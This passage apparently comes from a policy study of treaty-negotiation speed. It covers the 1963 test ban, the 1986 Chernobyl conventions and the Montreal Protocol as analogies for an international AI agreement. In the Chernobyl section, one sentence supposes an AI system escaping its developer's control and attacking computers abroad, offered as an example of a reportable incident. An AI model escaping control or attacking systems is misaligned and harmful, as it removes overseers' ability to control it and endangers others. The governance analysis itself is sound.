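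**Withdrawal** was the hardest point in the text. The Americans wanted a way out if China tested a bomb, and Harriman warned that the Senate might refuse to approve a treaty without one. Gromyko replied that any sovereign state could leave anyway, and a clause saying so would only make the treaty look weak. On 17 July Harriman tried calling it a "duration clause" (State Department, *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*). The Soviets answered on the 18th with a clause that allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances". Officials in Washington objected that this would let a party leave at 90 days' notice for any reason (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

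On 19 July Harriman insisted that the withdrawal clause mention nuclear explosions and hinted that the talks might break down over it. Gromyko would not let the treaty refer to possible violators, even without naming them (State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*). They found a solution three days later. By then the Soviet clause tied the circumstances to the contents of the treaty, and Harriman proposed keeping the Russian text but changing "extraordinary circumstances" to "extraordinary events" and "contents" to "subject matter" in the English translation (State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). A party may therefore withdraw, with three months' notice, if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests, which covers a Chinese bomb without mentioning one.

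France and China took no part in the negotiations, but the Soviets worried about France, an American ally that had tested nuclear weapons, and the Americans worried about China, a Soviet associate. The Soviet draft named France. Khrushchev dropped the reference on the first afternoon but reserved the right to reconsider if France kept testing, and Harriman said much the same about China. Washington later told Harriman that if the Soviets made a public statement about France, the United States would have to make one about China (State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*).

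Gromyko called a non-aggression pact the main difficulty in the talks and repeatedly asked to conclude it together with the test ban. Harriman and Hailsham answered that they had no authority to commit their NATO allies. Time's *Cold War* reported that West Germany feared the two agreements together would raise the standing of East Germany, which it did not recognise. When Harriman suggested that a pact should also guarantee access to West Berlin, Gromyko objected that this would widen it far beyond non-aggression. The Soviets settled for a promise in the communiqué that the three governments would consult their allies. Harriman had reported on the first day that Khrushchev seemed ready to go ahead without the pact (quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*).

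Gromyko offered to have the Soviet government serve as the treaty's depositary, or official custodian, and to hold the signing in Moscow. Harriman suggested the United Nations, a neutral country or all three governments as depositary. Gromyko described his offer as mere politeness and did not press it. All three governments became depositaries, and the ministers signed in Moscow.

| Point | US-British draft, August 1962 | Soviet position, 15–16 July 1963 | Treaty |
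|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | Banned only if debris crosses a border | Accepted | Same, with a full ban as a stated aim |
| Peaceful explosions | Allowed by consent of the three | No clause | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |
| Withdrawal | On three listed grounds, after calling a conference | No clause | For "extraordinary events", on three months' notice |
| Amendments | Veto for the three, two-thirds vote | Veto accepted | Veto for the three, simple majority |
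| France | Not named | Named, then dropped | Not named |
| Non-aggression pact | None | Wanted alongside the ban | Consultations promised in the communiqué |

Goodby recalls that the Soviets accepted the 1962 draft with very minor changes, which is fair for the ban itself, but the negotiators dropped one article and rewrote another. After the first afternoon, they no longer had to argue about how to verify compliance, which had taken up most of the previous five years. The remaining disputes were mainly about allies, procedure and withdrawal from the treaty, and three delegations in daily contact with their capitals could settle those in a week.

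### Did the missile crisis produce the treaty?

The best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the treaty is that the Soviet Union changed its answer to a proposal that had hardly changed. Kuznetsov refused a limited ban in August 1962, and Khrushchev accepted one in July 1963. In between, the crisis had brought both leaders close to nuclear war. Goodby thought there was clearly much truth in the usual view that "looking down the atomic barrel" made them want to act, and Burr and Montford agree that the danger increased interest in a treaty on both sides. On 19 December 1962, seven weeks after the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy dropping his absolute opposition to inspections. By June 1963 the two governments had also agreed to set up a hotline.

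The months after the December letter are harder to explain this way. Khrushchev's offer revived the comprehensive ban, and the winter talks failed over the number and conduct of inspections, just as earlier talks had. Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963. He publicly accepted one on 2 July, eight months after the crisis. The crisis had made both leaders keener to agree, but it had not changed how much Khrushchev would let inspectors see or the minimum number of inspections the Senate would accept.

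Kennedy's speech of 10 June came much closer to the Soviet change of position. It called for an end to the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev felt let down over the three inspections, and Goodby believed the speech reassured him that Kennedy could speak for the American government. Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt (quoted in a second State Department *Editorial Note*), but he said this the day after the treaty was initialled, so it is weak evidence of his motive. Nor did the speech start the process, since Khrushchev had already accepted an American and British proposal, made in April, to send senior envoys to Moscow. Private contacts had also contributed. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines the part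 that Cousins, an American magazine editor, played in the breakthrough.

Khrushchev also had reasons unconnected with Cuba. The Soviet quarrel with China was worsening, and a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was attacking Soviet policy at about the same time as the test ban talks. Harriman suggested on 18 July that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would be alone in refusing. Harriman called this a theory, and Khrushchev was unresponsive when the Americans tried to discuss China's bomb, but the theory fits the timing. Wang (2020), a thesis on Kennedy's response to the Sino-Soviet split, finds that the treaty in effect aggravated the split.

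Soviet concern about West Germany explains the timing less well. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, either alone or through a proposed NATO fleet, and a test ban would make that harder. But they already had this fear in August 1962, when they rejected the limited draft.

A test ban had also become easier to accept, because a government that has just finished a large series of tests gives up less by stopping than one about to begin. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and that the Soviet Union had quite enough missiles.

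The crisis probably made the treaty more likely, and may have been necessary. But it did not produce the text, which the Soviet Union accepted only after eight months and several other changes. For the many people who wanted a ban because of fallout, the alarming event was the Bravo test of 1954. Counting from that test, governments took more than nine years to agree.

### What the ten days bought

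The treaty began with three parties, and more than a hundred others eventually joined. France stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. China also stayed out. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty entered into force, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The American, British and Soviet governments stopped atmospheric testing, which Burr and Montford count as a significant success for public health.

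The treaty provided for no inspections, and each party relied on its own means of detecting tests. The American military chiefs made better monitoring a condition of their support. Kennedy also promised them the extensive programme of underground testing they wanted. Underground tests became routine and continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty delayed a full ban, because ending the most visible tests reduced public pressure for one.

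The same governments had begun negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1958, but it required intrusive checks, and states did not complete a treaty until 1996. That treaty had still not entered into force forty years after the Moscow talks. The ten days of talks in Moscow are therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly states could negotiate an AI halt only if the main governments already have a text and can detect violations without entering one another's territory.

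Some of the terms that the negotiators agreed on quickly later proved hard to change. In 1988 six countries without nuclear weapons proposed amending the treaty to cover underground tests. Enough parties supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. The United States announced that it would block any amendment, using the veto that Gromyko had accepted without argument on 16 July 1963.

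## Turning guidelines into treaties: the 1986 Chernobyl conventions

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, recounts that the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected high radiation on 28 April and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. No multilateral treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

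Five months later, states adopted two conventions, one on early notification of a nuclear accident and one on assistance after it. The negotiators already had two sets of non-binding guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. They did not have a complete draft treaty like the one Harriman took to Moscow in 1963.

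### Five months from accident to adoption

The drafting dates come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains both draft conventions and a record of the experts' final meeting.

| Event | Date | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's Board of Governors orders the drafting | 21 May 1986 | 25 |
| Government experts meet in Vienna | 21 July | 86 |
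| Experts agree on both texts | 15 August | 111 |
| IAEA's General Conference adopts both and opens them for signature | 26 September | 153 |
| Notification Convention enters into force | 27 October | 184 |
| Assistance Convention enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 306 |

Flakus and Johnson, two IAEA officials, call five months "a very short time span". Negotiators took 86 days to get from the mandate to the agreed texts, while the trade agreements that Moser and Rose timed in much the same way took an average of 28 months. Larger negotiations are usually slower, but these talks were quick even with experts from 62 states, who approved both texts by consensus.

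The Notification Convention became binding quickly because only three states had to consent, and they could do so by signature alone. According to Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a Dutch government list of the parties, about fifty states signed on the first day. Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia signed without requiring ratification, so the convention entered into force for them a month later. Most of the nuclear powers took longer to ratify. The Soviet Union ratified in December 1986, China in September 1987, the United States in September 1988, France in March 1989 and Britain in February 1990.

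Provisional application covered part of this gap. Both conventions allowed it, and the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the conference that adopted them, appealed to signatories to use it. Twelve did, according to the declarations collected by the IAEA. The Soviet Union applied both conventions from the day it signed. China, Britain and both German states also made declarations, but the United States and France did not. Britain's provisional application lasted more than three years and went only as far as its existing laws allowed. The Netherlands excluded the paragraph that would have made it liable for damage caused by foreign helpers. A footnote in the *United Nations Treaty Series* (1987) records the depositary's view that such declarations had only a de facto effect, so they were a weaker commitment than ratification.

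### The guidelines behind the texts

Governments had been discussing these subjects for years. Austria complained in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, that the IAEA was paying too little attention to the effects of nuclear plants across borders. The United States made a proposal in 1981. On 24 February 1982 the Board of Governors asked for a study of mutual assistance, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984). A group of experts prepared those guidelines in April 1983. Another group met in May 1984 and produced the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The Board's request, which began this work, came four years and two months before the Chernobyl accident.

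The IAEA intended both sets of guidelines as models for agreements between neighbouring countries. The assistance guidelines were already divided into numbered clauses on who would direct foreign helpers, who would pay them and who would be liable for damage. All nine operative chapters of these guidelines have a counterpart in the Assistance Convention. In many clauses, the main change was from "should" to "shall".

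| Subject | Guidelines | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | A release that "might transcend or has transcended an international boundary" and "could be of radiological safety significance" | One that "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release" and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| Weather data to send | "Information on meteorological and hydrological conditions, necessary for forecasting" how the release will spread | "Information on current and forecast meteorological and hydrological conditions", for the same purpose |
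| Ending assistance | Either side may request it "after appropriate consultations and after having given written notice" | Either side may request it "after appropriate consultations and by notification in writing" |

The facts that a state must report after an accident also follow the 1985 guidelines closely. The negotiators added the cause of the accident, if known or assumed, and the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

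They made larger changes to some clauses. Under the IAEA's assistance guidelines, the country receiving help was to pay for it unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The convention also allows free help, and asks donors to consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. The guidelines protected helpers from liability for damage. The convention kept most of this protection but made an exception for wilful misconduct in claims over harm to the helpers or their equipment.

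The negotiators also left out some of the 1985 guidelines' recommendations, so the binding text required less than the voluntary one. The guidelines had recommended joint emergency planning between neighbours, with regular exercises, and had tied notification to the emergency categories in a plant's own safety plan. At the final meeting, Argentina's expert complained that the convention omitted these recommendations. Iran had proposed mentioning advance emergency planning in the clause on agreements between neighbours, but withdrew the proposal after the American expert objected.

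The assistance guidelines were close to a prepared text, since experts from member states had worked through the clauses before the accident. The notification guidelines were less complete, but they supplied the definition of a reportable accident and most of the information list. Neither set contained the final clauses that a worldwide treaty needs. IAEA staff wrote working drafts of both conventions, which the agency later printed with the guidelines and the final texts. Australia's expert called these drafts invaluable, while Chile's considered the final texts more comprehensive.

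The guidelines were well worded, but before Chernobyl that had not been enough to produce a treaty. The American expert recalled that the international community had the guidelines but had not been ready to adopt such conventions until a few months earlier. Austria's expert said that turning them into treaties had required considerable political will. The accident created that will, and drafting took less time because negotiators could work from the guidelines.

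### What the IAEA contributed

The IAEA already had members from both sides of the Cold War. Experts from the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had worked on the 1984 recommendations with American, British and French experts. Of the 19 countries in that group, all except South Africa sent experts to the 1986 negotiations. The government responsible for the accident was therefore negotiating in an organisation it knew, on a subject it had discussed there two years earlier. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had also called for an international system for safe nuclear power on 14 May 1986, a week before the Board gave its mandate.

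The agency also had procedures and people in place. Its Board could open negotiations without first persuading states to create a new forum. Many governments kept permanent representatives in Vienna, and the Dutch representative, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, chaired the expert meeting. Three working groups divided up the issues, and the one handling reservations settled that issue on the last morning. When the experts finished in August, the Board already had a meeting due in September, followed two days later by a ministerial-level special session of the General Conference.

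The IAEA could also carry out the agreements once they were in force. It would pass on warnings and requests for help, keep a list of national contacts and act as depositary. States did not have to agree on how to design, staff or finance a new organisation, a task that can take up much of a negotiation.

The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, governments would probably have needed years to negotiate the conventions. It cites the nine years of talks on the law of the sea, but that treaty covered far more subjects, as the newsletter partly concedes. It also mentions the Mine Ban Treaty, which states negotiated in 14 months. An improvised conference on Chernobyl might have needed about a year. Chatham House also credits the IAEA with providing a venue, but gives equal weight to a cross-border threat to life that governments could not ignore.

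### Duties to warn and to help

Under the Notification Convention, a state that has a reportable accident must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected. It must then send details promptly, answer reasonable requests for more information and keep a contact point available around the clock, but it does not have to admit inspectors.

The Assistance Convention requires even less in an emergency. A state that receives a request for help must quickly decide whether it can provide any and on what terms, but it may refuse. Within the limits of their capabilities, parties also tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could make available.

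Neither convention limits the number, design or operation of any country's reactors, so a government could comply fully with both without modifying or closing any. The draft final document for the September conference reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear facilities. Brazil's expert was pleased that the conventions had no financial implications, and the American expert welcomed the fact that neither would by itself require additional resources for the IAEA.

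States could also decline some of the more awkward provisions. Under each convention, unresolved disputes go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out by declaration. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all did so. The Assistance Convention also lets states opt out of its provisions on the legal immunity of foreign helpers and on claims arising from their work. These clauses let the negotiators finish without persuading every government to accept every obligation, but they also meant that obligations could differ from state to state.

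### The dispute over nuclear weapons

The hardest question was whether states should have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, or fallout from weapons tests. On 11 August, four days before the meeting ended, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a duty to report any nuclear accident that could significantly affect another country. India's expert argued that radiation was equally dangerous whatever its source, and that if weapons were as safe as their owners said, there would be almost nothing to report.

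The American expert answered that accidents with weapons were not a large enough hazard to justify detailed obligations, and cited national security. Until the day before the final session, his instructions were to oppose any provision that covered weapons, even implicitly. Iran's expert had said he would block a consensus on a narrower text, and Spain's had repeatedly said that his country would not join one.

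The meeting adjourned on 14 August without agreement. The next morning several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try again. He consulted the nuclear-weapon states and the governments that had made proposals, and they agreed on a new Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents the convention doesn't otherwise cover. The experts approved both conventions that afternoon in a session of less than two hours.

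The compromise still covered military reactors, because Article 1 includes all reactors "wherever located". It left only weapons and weapons tests outside the mandatory system. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts also indicated at the meeting that their governments would report weapons accidents with effects abroad, and Britain confirmed this in writing when it signed. India still thought the convention defective, but signed it because all five nuclear-weapon states had by then given assurances.

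Article 3 and the promises that accompanied it gave Iran and Spain an excuse to drop a demand. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, this kind of excuse prevents deadlock. The United States could accept Article 3 because it created no obligation.

The experts left other disputes unsettled. A state has to report an accident only if the release could cross a border and have "radiological safety significance" for another state, and nobody defined that phrase. The Dutch expert pointed out that the country where the accident occurred would make both judgements first. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted the duty to apply whenever a government took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts replied that this went beyond their mandate, which covered accidents with possible effects abroad.

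The negotiators also left compensation for victims for later. Luxembourg's expert objected that a country that had caused an accident could help a neighbour and then charge it for the help. For that reason, he thought his government was unlikely to sign the Assistance Convention. Several participants called the two conventions a first step, and the chairman listed standardising terms and measurements as an urgent task.

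### Why the speed may not carry over

The Chernobyl conventions show that dozens of states, including rivals, can agree on binding texts within months of a crisis. They had usable wording and an organisation that could convene them at once, and the duties were easy to accept. The Notification Convention has also lasted. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

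It is harder to argue from this case that states could agree as quickly to give up something valuable, and the negotiations offer some evidence against it. The experts reused guidelines on contact points and weather data with little trouble, but a proposed duty to disclose weapons accidents nearly prevented a consensus, and disclosure was made optional. They postponed the question of compensation, which could have been expensive. They agreed quickly partly because they left out or weakened the obligations that governments most disliked.

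The later history of reactor safety rules supports the same conclusion. States did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it set out broad principles instead of detailed standards. Bargaining took up only part of that time, since drafting began in the early 1990s. Still, the same agency and the same accident did not quickly produce international rules on how to run a reactor.

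For AI, the closest equivalent to the Notification Convention would be an agreement to report dangerous incidents, such as a system escaping its developer's control and attacking computers abroad. Governments might realistically negotiate one in five months if they had already defined an incident and had an organisation to receive the reports. A halt to frontier training would require the leading countries to stop an activity they regard as a source of wealth and military power. The comparable demand in 1986 would have been for the Soviet Union to shut down its other Chernobyl-type reactors, and the experts' mandate did not cover that.

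## Adding limits to a framework treaty: the 1987 Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer is a part of the upper atmosphere where ozone gas absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In a common account, scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and alarmed governments agreed on the treaty two years later.

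Governments had decided to draft an ozone treaty four years before scientists reported the ozone hole. By the time of that report, they had concluded one treaty, the Vienna Convention, but had failed to agree on a second that would limit CFCs. The ozone negotiators therefore started with a draft treaty that was nearly complete except for its most important article, whereas the Chernobyl negotiators started from guidelines.

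### From hypothesis to binding limits

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), written by the chief American negotiator, recounts their reasoning. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had proposed a year earlier that chlorine at that height would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, though in 1974 nobody had yet measured any loss.

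In May 1985 British scientists published measurements showing that early-spring ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, a drop that no model had predicted.

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CFC hypothesis, 1974 | Adoption of the protocol, 16 September 1987 | About 13 years |
| Decision to draft an ozone treaty, 26 May 1981 | Adoption | 6 years 4 months |
| Vienna Convention, 22 March 1985 | Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | 2 months |
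| Vienna Convention | Adoption | 2 years 6 months |
| Ozone hole reported | Protocol talks open, 1 December 1986 | 18 months |
| Ozone hole reported | Adoption | 2 years 4 months |
| Protocol talks open | Adoption | 9½ months |
| Adoption | Entry into force, 1 January 1989 | 15½ months |
| Ozone hole reported | Entry into force | 3 years 7 months |

Going by the timetable they agreed in April 1987, delegations met for only 26 days in the nine and a half months. That total covers the three negotiating rounds, two smaller summer meetings and the final conference in Montreal. But governments had announced in March 1985 that they would go on negotiating a CFC protocol. Moser and Rose would count from that announcement, which gives 30 months, slightly longer than the average trade agreement in their study.

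### What governments had before the hole

In May 1981 the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) decided to start work on a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific limits to later treaties called protocols. Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft to the first negotiating session in January 1982, and by October 1983 they had also submitted draft limits on CFCs.

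UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985), written that January, contains the fourth revised draft of a CFC protocol. The draft's 13 articles cover matters such as reporting, research, technical assistance, finance and entry into force. It gives two incompatible versions of Article II, the article on limits.

Canada introduced one version on behalf of six countries, the Toronto group. Each party would choose from four options, most of them aimed at spray cans. Within four years, a party could, for example, cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 80% or its total CFC use by 20%. The European Community's version would have stopped any increase in the capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, and cut their use in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level.

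Each side was largely asking the other to do what it had already done itself. According to Parson (1993), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, which they considered a frivolous use, and Canada and Sweden did much the same. The European Community adopted its own precautionary measures in 1980.

Each side also had a good objection to the other's proposal. The American expert pointed out that the European cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The Europeans replied that a ban on aerosols would do nothing about growth in other uses. Figures from UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, supported the Europeans. Since 1976, use of the two main CFCs in aerosols had fallen by 51%, but their other uses had grown by 56%.

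The Vienna conference of March 1985 adopted neither of the two versions it received. The Vienna Convention commits its parties to research, exchange of information and "appropriate measures", but does not limit any chemical. A resolution in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) acknowledged that the experts had not finished the protocol. It asked UNEP to reconvene them, arrange a workshop on the costs and effects of controls, and call a conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits this resolution with making immediate action possible once scientists had reported the ozone hole. Governments had therefore chosen the year of the Montreal conference before they knew of the hole.

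UNEP held the workshop in two parts in 1986. At the first, participants reviewed CFC production, uses and existing regulations. At the second, held in Leesburg, United States, in September, they compared control strategies against agreed criteria. UNEP gave delegates the results of both parts as background papers, including its *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), so they had a common analysis of the options before they began negotiating.

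### How the negotiators settled the limits

Talks opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986. UNEP had expected 55 governments, but only 25 came, and China and India were absent (U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*). Delegates worked from the fifth revised draft, and the limits were the main difficulty. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) shows that in the first week a small group went through the articles on meetings, the secretariat, finance and entry into force, and made mostly minor changes.

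The United States proposed a freeze followed by phased cuts of up to 95%, which would have affected far more than spray cans. The European Community proposed holding production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at about the 1986 level and considering further steps later. It also asked to postpone the second round of talks from February to April, because its ministers would not discuss the subject until late March. Other delegations objected that everyone had known the date since September 1985, and UNEP kept the February date.

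Two questions of measurement had to be settled before the percentages meant anything. The first was whether to limit what a country produced or what it consumed, where:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption of CFCs. Under a production limit alone, a country that exports CFCs could protect its own users by exporting less, leaving importing countries with the shortage. A consumption limit requires the country to reduce its own use. The Europeans preferred a production limit because it was simpler to enforce, but another delegate warned that freezing production at the 1986 level would give existing producers a monopoly.

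The second question was how to compare chemicals that do different amounts of damage. In April scientists gave each one an ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1. Negotiators then agreed to limit the chemicals in combination:

weighted total = (mass₁ × potential₁) + (mass₂ × potential₂) + …

In 1985 the world produced about 340 million kilograms of CFC-11, 440 million of CFC-12 and 160 million of CFC-113. The first two had an ozone-depletion potential of 1 and the third 0.8, so the weighted total was 908 million kilograms. A country could meet a combined limit by cutting whichever chemical was cheapest to replace, and delegates had fewer figures to argue over.

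The base year was easier to choose. Nearly all the experts at the February session favoured 1985 or 1986, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), and the treaty uses 1986.

By then the Europeans had accepted a freeze and the principle of some reduction. In April Tolba met the heads of delegation privately and got agreement on a 20% cut after the freeze. The delegations still disagreed about a further 30% cut. According to a U.S. State Department paper, the European Community and Japan wanted this second cut to take effect only if a majority of parties later voted for it. Canada, the Nordic countries and several others wanted it to take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. The treaty follows the second approach. Both percentages refer to the base year, so the cuts total 50%. They would reduce the weighted total of 908 million to 726 million and then to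 454 million.

The American government had not yet settled its own position. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies opposed the second cut, and early in 1987 began to question the science as well. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes an analysis from that May by the president's economic advisers, who had initially been sceptical. They estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The second cut, a further 30%, would prevent another 78,700. Reagan approved the automatic second cut in late June, days before the next meeting in Brussels. If he had rejected it, the United States would have had to abandon its main demand less than three months before the final conference.

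### Trade limits and the grace period

Countries outside the treaty could have profited from it by making CFCs and selling them to the parties. In February a group of experts drafted an article that would ban imports from non-parties, possibly exempting those that obeyed the limits anyway. They provisionally concluded that world trade rules would allow this under the exception for protecting health. The final text required parties to ban bulk imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. The ban made staying out less attractive and let the negotiators finish without first persuading every country.

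Developing countries used few CFCs and did not want the treaty to hold back their growth. Argentina's representative said industrialised countries caused more than 80% of the pollution. The Soviet Union proposed exempting developing countries completely, while Canada suggested exempting any country that used less than the world average of 0.16 kilograms per person. The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay compliance by ten years.

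Few of those countries took part in the bargaining, as Ghana's representative complained in April. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that it was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". The negotiators left open how poorer countries would pay for new technology, and India and China joined only after the parties agreed on a fund in 1990. Postponing an expensive question let the negotiators finish sooner, as it had with compensation after Chernobyl.

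Negotiators disagreed until the last days over how many ratifications the treaty would need to take effect. The White House wanted broad participation so that American companies would not bear the costs alone. At Montreal, diplomats feared that a late American proposal could delay the treaty indefinitely (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*). The conference settled on 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

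The protocol also could not take effect before the Vienna Convention did. Only seven countries had ratified the convention by December 1986, and it entered into force on 22 September 1988, three and a half years after its adoption (United Nations' *The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985)). The framework had saved drafting time, but governments had to ratify two treaties.

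### Did the ozone hole hasten agreement?

People understandably credit the ozone hole for the protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes news of the hole as a worldwide sensation, with rumours of blind sheep and fears for the scientists at the South Pole. Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, wrote during the negotiations that the hole had set off a burst of research, activism and international meetings. UNEP's deputy director mentioned it when he opened the talks in December 1986. Argentina's representative, whose country lay close to the hole, also mentioned it.

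Governments had also changed their positions. In January 1985 neither the Toronto group nor the European Community would accept the other's version of Article II. By April 1987 both had agreed to a freeze and a 20% cut, which was more than the Community had offered before the discovery.

Benedick remembers the ozone hole playing a smaller role in the arguments. During the talks, most scientists regarded it as alarming but anomalous, because it did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. He describes the protocol as preventive action, based on theories rather than proven damage. As a negotiator, he has some reason to emphasise his own foresight, but the meeting records support him. West Germany's representative, for example, argued for severe restrictions while acknowledging that scientists had not yet established a strict causal link between CFCs and harm to health.

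The forecasts that negotiators used did not include the hole either. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, because European and American delegates had left the February round with different predictions. The modellers ran nine scenarios and got similar results. They predicted that a true global freeze on CFC emissions would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050, whereas the seasonal loss at Halley Bay was 40%. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session records Tolba's conclusion that nobody could still oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed.

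The argument for acting under uncertainty also predated the discovery. In January 1985 the American expert warned that ozone might decline suddenly once chlorine reached a critical level, and argued against waiting for complete accuracy. The discovery did not bring the talks forward either. They began 18 months after it was published and ended in the year governments had already chosen. Parson pays particular attention to how international institutions influenced the outcome, and UNEP's calendar is a good example.

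The ozone hole probably made governments more willing to compromise, especially those under pressure from voters, but that kind of influence is hard to judge from the records of the formal sessions. The draft, the mandate and the deadline did not come from the hole's discovery. The protocol was adopted 28 months after the hole was reported, but four years of work had preceded that report.

Its clearest effect came after the signing. While delegates were settling the text in Montreal, scientists were flying a converted spy plane and a laboratory aircraft through the Antarctic stratosphere. Their first results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international review confirmed that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible and found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia.

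### Substitutes and DuPont's change of position

Some accounts attribute the agreement to DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986, before the formal talks, it backed international limits. According to these accounts, the company had profitable substitutes ready and stood to gain from a treaty.

The substitutes were less ready than that suggests. The scientists' table from April 1987 lists three promising chemicals, CFC-123, CFC-132b and CFC-134a, and shows no commercial production of any of them in 1985. Industry had replacements for some uses. Canada's expert had said in 1985 that alternatives for spray cans cost less than CFCs, but that those for refrigeration and foam were expensive. Benedick recalls that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union still maintained that alternatives did not exist or would cost too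 much.

American producers had another reason to want a treaty. The State Department expected that, without one, the courts would force the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. A treaty would also restrict foreign competitors, which would have appealed to DuPont whether or not its substitutes were ready.

The company's change of position made it easier for American negotiators to ask for deep cuts. In February 1987 their representative contrasted American industry's willingness to develop substitutes with the short-term interests he thought guided some other countries. But the company's change did not settle the argument in Washington, where Hodel's group fought on until June. The treaty in turn gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. Sweden's representative wanted it to make clear to producers that they should look for alternatives, and Benedick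 credits the protocol with transforming entire industries within a few years. In 1987 the negotiators needed enough confidence in future substitutes to accept a 50% cut over about ten years.

### Modest limits that the parties could tighten

The delegates could reach agreement without deciding whether CFCs should eventually be eliminated. At the April session Tolba had proposed a freeze in 1990 and then a 20% cut every two years, reaching zero by 2000. Governments agreed to much smaller cuts and to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They tightened the limits at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992.

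| For developed countries | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deep cuts in CFCs | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 75% from 1994 |
| End of CFC production and consumption | No date | 2000 | 1996 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |

In London, less than three years after Montreal, governments accepted the end date Tolba had proposed. The new evidence had made the case for that date much stronger, and they did not need a new treaty to act.

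The parties can change the protocol in two ways. The faster is an adjustment, which alters the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party without further ratification, and a qualified majority can adopt one if the parties cannot reach consensus. Both the London and the Copenhagen meetings used this procedure, according to a United Nations handbook. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, while the London amendment took more than two years, until August 1992. The list of controlled chemicals has since grown from eight to more than 90, according to Benedick.

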